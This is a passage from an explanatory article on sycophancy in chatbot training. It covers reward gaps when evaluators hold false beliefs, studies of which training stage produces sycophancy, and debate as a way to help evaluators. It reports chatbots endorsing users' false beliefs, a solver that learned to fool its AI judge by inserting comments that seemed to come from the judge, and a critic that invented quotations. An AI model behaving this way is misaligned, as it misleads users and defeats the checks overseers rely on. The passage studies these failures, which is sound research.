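Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among endorsing answers, and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. In the example with 62%, λ equals the reward gap of 0.49, so the two kinds of answer get equal scores and the share stays at 40%. The researchers prove that, of all the ways to prevent a rise, this one changes the trained chatbot least. It doesn't remove the sycophancy that was already there.

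To apply the penalty, the developer needs a reliable way to detect when the chatbot endorses a user's belief, which is hard when an answer implies agreement without stating it. The developer also has to know that the belief is false, or the penalty would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with people who are right. This is easy for a famous myth but much harder for the questions that scalable oversight is meant for, and on a question of values there is no false belief to penalise. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty in training, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting points for agreement reduced sycophancy.

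### Do real reward models favour agreement?

To find out how common such reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and either added a user's wrong guess or had the user object to the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human choices.

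The reward models gave the supportive answers a higher average score than the factual ones on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. This is a minority, but training would encourage the mistake on those prompts. Some of the difference in scores may be due to style, because the instructions that produced supportive answers may also have made them warmer or more assertive.

The researchers next tested whether these gaps predict the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Larger values of N made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. A model that had gone through full RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the version it started from.

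These experiments support the second half of the argument, that biased scores produce a sycophantic model, but they don't show why the scores were biased. Nobody asked the people who made the original choices what they believed, so self-agreement may explain most of the gap or hardly any of it.

Other researchers have recently questioned how much of a chatbot's sycophancy comes from human preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. After the models had learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, but before any training on preferences, they were already about as sycophantic as they would end up. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others.

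*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already gave weight to a user's claim when it appeared in the question. The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objected came mostly from later training, but it also appeared before the preference stage. Preference training then reduced this tendency in one family of models, while in another it rose at every stage.

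These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' mathematics, in which optimisation can increase sycophancy but can't create it. In the worked example, the initial 40% must already have a source, and preference training can then increase or reduce sycophancy. But the results suggest that better evaluators wouldn't solve the whole problem. However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the example answers were written by other AI models that had themselves been through preference training, so human preferences may have shaped the examples indirectly.

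### Would helping evaluators break the link?

Assistance can reverse the reward gap without correcting every evaluator, as long as it brings the share who choose the false answer below half. In the debates in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, 45% of judges who started wrong ended up right, and 15% of those who started right ended up wrong. As a rough estimate, if 62% of evaluators initially preferred the false answer and switched at these rates, about 40% would prefer it after a debate. Training at β = 2 would then lower the share of false answers from the chatbot in the example from 40% to 23%, whereas without the debates it would raise that share to 64%.

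The same rates show how widespread a false belief has to be before most evaluators choose the false answer.

| Help | Share of evaluators who must start out wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Consultancy | 81% |
| Debate | 87% |
| Debate, with judges who were confident at the start | 69% |

By this rough calculation, debate would keep most of evaluators' false beliefs out of the training data, though it would work less well on beliefs they are sure of. Consultancy would do almost as well, because it too corrected wrong judges more often than it misled right ones.

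The calculation is optimistic in several ways. The rates are averages over many claims, and people are probably slower to give up a widespread myth than an ordinary mistake. The judges spent about 11 minutes on each claim, which few companies would pay for on every comparison. They were also judging whether a claim was true, not which of two replies was better, so a judge who had learned the truth might still have chosen the kinder reply, and the sycophancy that comes from politeness would remain.

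Evaluators' deference to an AI assistant could make things worse. If the assistant endorses a false belief and 80% of evaluators follow its advice, the reward gap is 1.39, the same as if everyone had already held the belief. At β = 2, the chatbot in the example would then repeat the mistake 91% of the time.

### Training with an AI critic

Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to consider feedback that doesn't come from people, including debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of debate in this role at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human evaluators. Reward hacking means earning high scores by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

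The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which wasn't trained further and could solve only about two-thirds of the problems. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of unfavourable votes. The same model played both solver and critic, and it improved at both. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

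Without the critic, the solver's accuracy improved early and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. The solver had learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that appeared to come from the judge. It was doing this in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. With the critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

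| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the ordinary AI judge and training on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more because, on a task without an answer key, a developer couldn't see when accuracy had started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

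The critic learned to attack nearly everything rather than advise honestly, even though the researchers had told it in some versions to confirm correct solutions. It often quibbled over the wording of the problem. In early tests without a word limit, the judge favoured long critiques, so the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply in a further round made the weakened judge more reliable, which fits Irving and colleagues' view that rebuttals expose lies.

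Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic that was rewarded only for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It improved very slowly, although the same kind of model learned to recognise correct solutions well in a separate test. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were hard to change or that its votes were too noisy for the critic to learn from. If an AI judge with no stake in a mathematics problem is hard to persuade of the truth, people with firm opinions may be harder to persuade.

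The experiment shows that debate can keep a weak judge from being fooled more and more as training continues. But the judge was a model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human beliefs. The judge was swayed mainly by length, an authoritative tone and claims it hadn't checked, and a critic can expose these weaknesses by pointing to a missing step. A person who believes laboratories fake their results, however, may reject even a sound test, and someone without a laboratory can't redo the test the way a judge can redo a calculation.

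Training would then reward the critic for appealing to the evaluators' belief. When the solver gives the true answer, the critic has to argue against it, and the easiest way to win votes may be to say what the evaluators already think. The critic might not find that argument in a single debate, but over many thousands of debates, training would make it more common each time it worked.
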